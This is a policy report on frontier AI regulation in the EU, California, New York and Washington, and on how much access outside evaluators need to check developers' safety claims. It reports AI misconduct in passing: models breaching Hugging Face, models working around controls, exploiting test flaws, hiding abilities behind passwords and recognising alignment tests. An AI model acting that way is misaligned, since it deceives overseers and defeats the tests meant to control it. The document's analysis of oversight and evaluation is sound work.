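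| EU, largest general-purpose models | A safety framework, a report on each model, and incident reports | Model report by launch, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office, which can test the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | A public framework and release report, confidential summaries on internal use, and incident reports | Release report by launch, incidents within 15 days | The Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation |
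| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| US federal government | Early access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Government testers | No published penalty specific to the scheme |

### High-risk systems in Europe

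The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. For most of these systems, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) follows a procedure called internal control. Under *Annex VI* (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu), the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements. It can start selling the system after signing a declaration that the system complies.

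This is self-certification, but without the exact limits that American carmakers' standards set. The AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and it relies on technical standards to make such words testable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Commission's proposal to postpone these duties depended on whether the standards, and the bodies that would assess systems, were ready. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

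Providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose internal control only if they have followed the official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. They may pick any notified body, so they can look for a lenient one, as European carmakers can. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which a public authority assesses instead.

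National authorities will do most of the checking once these systems are on sale, but many governments have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, despite an August 2025 deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

### Reports on the largest general-purpose models

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach this level, so the AI Office can know about the model well before its release. The office then learns about the model's safety mainly through the Code of Practice.

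The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff, note that these companies can expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Companies that sign therefore disclose more routinely but have a lighter burden.

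A signatory's model report describes the model, the risks the company looked for, the results of its tests and its reasons for going ahead. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It must attach any reports from outside evaluators and justify its choice of evaluators.

By default, the Code requires outside evaluation of each new frontier model. The developer may skip this if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The requirement goes further than the companies' own frameworks, but the developer decides first whether an exception applies. A company that has just released one well-studied model could call its successor "similarly safe" and test it only in-house, and the AI Office would have to read the justification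 critically to notice a weak case. The Code also recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model, which is long for an industry that releases models every few months.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must investigate the root cause and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident report is still the company's own account, but it describes a specific event that victims, customers or the police may also have seen.

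### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had several ways to check these submissions. It prefers to start with informal discussions with the provider, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission says the Office's formal powers are for cases where these discussions fall short.

The first formal step is a request for information. A provider can be fined just for refusing to answer, as Stan reports, and can also be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office can therefore make it riskier for a developer to slant a statement by asking the same question again in a formal request.

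If the developer's answers are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or deeper access, including to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office's first requests, sent in August, were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggested. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that he was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. No fine, recall or compulsory test appears to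 have followed by early December.

Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can run tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A team of the current size could examine a few models closely or many superficially, so it will do better if it chooses targets by risk, as in drug inspection.

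The Commission also has to find out about problems in time. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had breached Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened complaint channels for the public and for businesses that build on these models, as well as a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

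### California's disclosure law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

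The law doesn't require third parties to take part, so a developer can comply by reporting that none did. It also covers only assessments the developer made under its own framework. If a developer ran an extra test that its framework doesn't mention and disliked the result, it could probably leave the test out of the report.

The ban on false statements closes part of this gap. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It therefore targets deception and carelessness, and would rarely apply to an honest company that designs a weak test and believes the result.

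California's legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, their amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. Suppose again that a misleading report is worth $1 billion to a company, which loses this gain and pays the fine if it is caught. The state would have to catch 99.9% of such reports to deter them, compared with 62.5% in the earlier European example. Even if the Attorney General proved 100 separate violations, the state would have to catch 91%. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits may worry a large developer more than the fine does.

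SB 53 also does not assign any agency to test models or inspect records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The whistleblower rules are fairly strong. Staff who manage catastrophic risks can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Developers must also keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a lawsuit requires it.

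The same amendments narrowed the incidents that a developer must report. Unauthorised access to a model's files and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. If authorities hear only about injuries, they won't learn of near misses that could warn them about a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt.

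The Assure Act, a new California bill, would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

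OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said its tests had found no such autonomy in the model, although the company had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

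The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied. A court could still disagree with OpenAI's reading. But a developer that wants to avoid such disputes has a reason to make vaguer promises, because the law penalizes it for breaking its framework and hardly at all for having a weak one. A developer can also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and a justification.

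### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of California's SB 53 but differs in ways that could make evidence easier to check. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, whereas California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" the risk. In California, a company can change the three-month schedule for its summaries on internal use by notifying the state, but in New York it needs the state's agreement.

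The larger difference from California is that New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for in proportionate shares. The office can write further reporting rules, including on what a company must disclose after an incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California would need new legislation to do the same. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details before they operate a frontier model in New York, and can owe $1,000 a day if they don't correct false information in it. This filing resembles a registration, since the office does not have to judge whether the model is safe.

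Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments increasingly agree on the outline of such rules but not on definitions or scope. For example, the EU's threshold for computing power is a tenth of California's, and the EU's Code covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not list. One safety assessment may therefore not satisfy every authority.

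### Voluntary access in Washington

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. The government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which examines models under voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI concentrates on national security, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government may know more about these threats than the company does because it can use classified information.

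Hatheway doubts that this amounts to oversight, arguing that a review with no consequences cannot hold a company to account. CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

An executive order followed in June. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

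*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The events of June support that description, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will not feel free to refuse early access, whatever the order calls it. However, there have been only two cases, and a formal licence would apply to every model above some threshold.

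If this is licensing, it lacks most of the features that make licensing a useful check on evidence. The FDA tells drug companies in advance what kind of trial it expects, gives them reasons for a refusal, and publishes reviews of the drugs it approves. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its AI framework. The public record doesn't show whether officials relied on Anthropic's own tests, on CAISI's or on intelligence, or what changed their minds by 1 July. Other developers therefore can't learn what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't tell whether officials checked the evidence well.

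Early access at least lets the federal government run its own tests, so the government relies less on the developer's account than California does. A company that lies in the process also risks prosecution, because knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime even when the company volunteered the information. That rule, like California's, does little to address honest errors or badly chosen tests.

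### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to replace voluntary arrangements with legal requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The law would also let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

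The EU already asks for the first two of these. The power over training and the waiting period would be new. They answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because a law would also stop its American competitors, though not its Chinese ones.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, here by burdening their smaller rivals. OpenAI faced similar suspicion in August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after lobbying against the bill a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly be meant to prevent a catastrophe, but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

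The suspicion is reasonable, because a fixed cost of testing burdens a small company more and the largest developers have the most experience with such tests. How justified it is depends on the details of the law. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from its main duties, and a waiting period for much stronger models would probably restrict the leading companies first. The companies' motives don't determine whether outside testing would produce better evidence, but they are a good reason for legislators not to let those companies write the tests.

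### The case against approval before release

Amodei's plan would let the government block some training, which is weaker than premarket approval. Many people who want more scrutiny of AI still hesitate to copy the FDA. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. The Codex dispute is a problem for this view because it shows that a developer can dispute what it committed to.

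A stronger objection is that an approver would have no test with known error rates, so its approval might reassure the public more than the evidence justified.

Delaying releases would also have drawbacks. A model that can find security flaws can help defenders repair them, and a later version may be safer than the one it replaces. If an office of 36 people had to approve every major update, it would either hold up many harmless ones or approve updates with little scrutiny. But an authority that acts only after release may be too late, particularly for models whose files anyone can download, because it cannot recall the copies.

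Approval before release would also miss dangers that arise inside the company. At least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack. Amodei's controls would start earlier, during training and internal use, but the authority would then have to judge an unfinished model when its developer has run few of the tests.

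## How much access do outside testers of AI models need?

The access an outside tester needs depends on the claim it is checking. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot refuses a blunt request for a poison recipe. But to check that a company's unreleased models have never tried to evade its controls, a tester needs the company's logs.

### Five levels of access

The table starts with the access that is easiest to get. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, here on examples the tester chooses. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the values it calculates with them while processing an input.

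| Access | A claim the tester can check | A claim that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | The product refuses plain requests for help with a weapon | The underlying model doesn't know enough to help |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The model gives no useful help even when it complies | Further training would not bring out more ability |
| Fine-tuning | Cheap retraining does not uncover a hidden ability | The model would behave as well if it did not suspect a test |
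| Weights and activations | Good behaviour survives when the tester suppresses internal signs of recognising a test | Training never rewarded the model for cheating |
| Records, staff and incident logs | The company investigated the alarms its monitors raised | Nothing happened that the monitors missed |

Fine-tuning is useful because a model may have abilities that it doesn't show when asked. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning the models on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to restore the hidden ability. A tester who could only send prompts might have concluded that the ability was missing.

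Access to a company's logs helps outside testers most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model works around its controls in one of every 10,000 outputs, about the highest rate consistent with what Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. A tester who samples 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing a case. The company's logs of a million outputs would contain about 100 cases, although someone would still have to find them.

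A tester may have only one of two kinds of access, to the developer's records or to the model's weights. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Testers can use such documents to find gaps in an argument, but not to establish what a model can do. Conversely, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its activations without learning how its developer trained it.

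### What has changed since 2024

In early 2024 most outside testers could only send prompts and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that testers who can see a model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to make it fail, instead of guessing, and can investigate why it failed. It also called for giving auditors documents on training and internal testing. *Under the radar?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) reported that evaluation was voluntary at the time and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company got limited access.

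Developers have since given outside testers much more access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chain of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

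The debate is now more about whether testers can examine a model before it is finished than about how deeply they can examine it afterwards. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons for starting sooner: a model can do damage inside a company long before release; the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone would miss; and the model may recognise the test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work itself, but the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model, supports the argument.

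### How much confidence an audit can give

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At Level 1, the auditor examines a particular system, largely using information from the company, so the conclusion is only as good as that information. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole, so a reader could be reasonably confident that the safeguards exist in practice as well as on paper.

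An auditor at Level 3 would assume even less and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. Governments would want Level 4, which is meant to rule out serious deception, before relying on an audit to enforce a treaty.

Higher levels require access to more than the model. Brundage and colleagues list training processes, governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. Computing records, for example, could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

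They also want every audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Otherwise a company could update a model a week after the audit and keep citing the report.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. They can use almost the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

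Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside testers "employee level" access. The pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

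| Evaluator and host | Scope and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff, ongoing since October | No veto, narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a later test of its monitors planned | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could work against the company undetected, by six staff over four months | Two reports, with redactions |
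| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating, over six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an audit.

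The nonprofit Transluce describes its terms of access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and says they fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model that helped to breach Hugging Face, but they can't publish results about it. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

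Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by staff, but it also gives the company some control over what they can reveal. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency". These rights help readers treat OpenAI's silence as a possible warning, which they could not do if the refusal were secret.

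A developer can redact a great deal even when it has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and describe much of what was missing, but readers still have to trust its judgement for much of the argument.

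No US law requires either company to host these evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

Government institutes also test by agreement with the companies, but they get narrower access. Anthropic has given CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on its safeguards, and live scores from the filters that block harmful requests. Officials can use these to examine the models and safeguards, while METR's team at Anthropic can also observe how the company works.

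### Turning access into evidence

Testers with good access can still run bad tests, which is the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). To produce useful evidence, they need a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it.

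Apollo's answer is to ask developers for four claims, set out in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Demanding tests found no tendency to do so.
- No model attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect any reasoning about it.

One logged attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. The claim about training is much harder to settle, because a reward meant for useful work can also encourage cheating that nobody notices. Cotra's objection therefore still applies to part of Apollo's list, but evaluators can at least use the list to decide which records to ask for.

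The tester must also try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a British government test of cyberattack skills in which raising the model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit. A tester with complete access but a small computing budget would have underestimated the danger.

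A high score can also be misleading. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. They could make this correction because they had access to how the model reached its results.

Apollo's test of a later model, GPT-5.5, also shows why testers often need deeper access to judge whether their evidence is reliable. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release, and the model answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the reassuring result.

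Time, skill and influence matter as well. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce's six weeks may be enough to judge some of OpenAI's tests but not to follow a model through training. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in 2027.

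A regulator can start judging an evaluator's report by asking three questions that Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, recommends to policymakers: what did the developer claim, what did the evaluator test, and do the two match?

### Objections to deeper access

Deeper access could make theft easier. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a small nonprofit may be easier to attack than a large company. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses.

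Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's premises and machines, without taking a copy of the weights. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use this arrangement. However, the developer may be able to watch what evaluators do, so those who want to surprise the developer need some privacy.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information could serve safety as well as profit, if the rivals it would help are less careful. But companies can keep information from competitors and still share it with regulators. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality, and in some cases giving regulators the unredacted report.

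The same approach works for dangerous information, such as a method of getting around a model's biological safeguards. An evaluator can tell the public that the safeguards failed but give the method only to the developer and the authorities. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the method, so a second trusted evaluator should repeat it.

Deep access is expensive for developers, who must provide computing power, secure workspaces and senior staff time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Few small developers could afford anything similar. However, Brundage and colleagues set Level 2 as a goal only for the leading developers, which also present the greatest risk.

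Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its bank supervision, and he found that its examiners had been too deferential to banks. AI evaluators start out closer to the companies they test than bank examiners do to banks. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

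Evaluators also want to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, an industry standard for independent evaluation, does not stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. He adds that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which should help with job offers but can't remove the fear of losing access, because the company still decides whom to admit. A legal right of access would do more to reduce that fear.

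### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

A developer may want to protect its model's weights, while an outside tester may want to keep its questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train the next model to pass. Google DeepMind has begun to test a technical way to protect both, using "cryptographically secure environments" (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

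One way to build such an environment is with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. The developer and the tester first agree on a program to run the test. The enclave then produces a signed record proving that it is running only that program. After both sides check the record, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

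This protects both secrets, but the record proves only which program ran, and the developer could have loaded a safer model than the one it sells. The tester therefore needs a digital fingerprint of the tested model and a way to compare it with the model in use.

A score alone also doesn't show how the model got it. METR could not have cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from 13 hours to six if it had seen only the score. The two sides could agree to release a random sample of transcripts as well, though each transcript would reveal a question to the developer. Enclaves seem best suited to tests with clear right answers, and least suited to open-ended investigations of misaligned behaviour.

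In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several makers' hardware enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. If the developer houses the machine, the tester may therefore want a trusted third party to guard it.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Some researchers test AI products without an agreement with the developer. They have only the access the public has, but they choose their own questions. Their work can break a company's terms of service, especially if they try to get around its safeguards, and the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue.

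Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project even without a lawsuit.

American law gives outside testers only partial protection. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue. It is also unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice rather than for security flaws. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from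 companies' terms of service.

Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators to whom they give access, if the evaluators follow rules such as leaving users' data alone. The protection is less clear for testers the companies have not invited.

A blanket exemption would go too far because a person seeking instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted protections for researchers who follow established good practice, who would still be liable for harm they cause carelessly. A legislator could require testers to report dangerous findings privately to the company and give it a fixed time to respond before publishing. The time limit is essential because without it a company could use the disclosure rules to keep an unwelcome result from the public.

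## Do outside tests confirm what AI developers report, and does anyone act on them?

In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, outside testers mostly agreed with AI developers that the risk was low, but sometimes found that the developer was more confident than its evidence justified. When outside testers found a serious hazard, the developer seldom published a specific fix.

### Four ways to check a claim

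An outsider can follow the developer's reasoning, reanalyse its data, rerun its test, or test the same claim by another method. The Frontier Model Forum calls a check "confirmation" if the outsider uses the developer's methods and evidence, and "robustness" if the outsider uses its own methods.

| Check | Category | What agreement shows | What disagreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reasoning | Confirmation | The conclusion follows, if the evidence is sound | The argument has a gap, though its conclusion may be true |
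| Reanalyse the data | Confirmation | The result doesn't depend on the developer's choice of analysis | The result depends on that choice, or someone made an error |
| Rerun the test | Confirmation | The result was probably not a fluke or a mistake in execution | The test is unstable, someone ran it wrongly, or the model has changed |
| Test another way | Robustness | The claim survives a test with different weaknesses | One test is wrong, or the two measure different things |

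A rerun's score can also differ from the original by chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the scores from two runs will differ by more than 10 percentage points about one time in seven. An outsider who gets 61% where the developer reported 50% hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

A claim usually has the strongest support when two different methods agree on it, because they are unlikely to share a flaw. This support can be weaker for AI models, since a model that detects that it is being tested might behave well in both tests.

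### A weak argument for a correct conclusion

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows why a regulator should judge an argument separately from its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not accept that the company's staff survey established this. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of any public report that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research.

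By then the model had been on sale for months. A regulator deciding before the release could not have used that experience and would have had only the weak argument.

METR published one review of the original report and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. It had done the same in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found the evidence in that report generally clear, and Anthropic sent it a revised version three weeks after the first. In both cases, METR described changes to the report but none to the model.

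Reviewers can also check some of the underlying data if the developer shares them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that models acting on their own would help cause a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". To review that report, METR (2025) received the full text, a draft of the company's internal review and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's report. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't tell whether it describes an experiment accurately.

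### Was AI doubling the speed of Anthropic's research?

Under Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated research if AI doubles the speed of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

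METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR then made its own estimate over 11 weeks, using Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration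 to AI assistance.

The range is so wide that the choice of analysis can determine whether the company has crossed the threshold of two. METR's estimate also covers only well-defined tasks, whereas the policy concerns progress in general. METR's findings therefore qualify Anthropic's claim but do not refute it. Outsiders cannot settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions.

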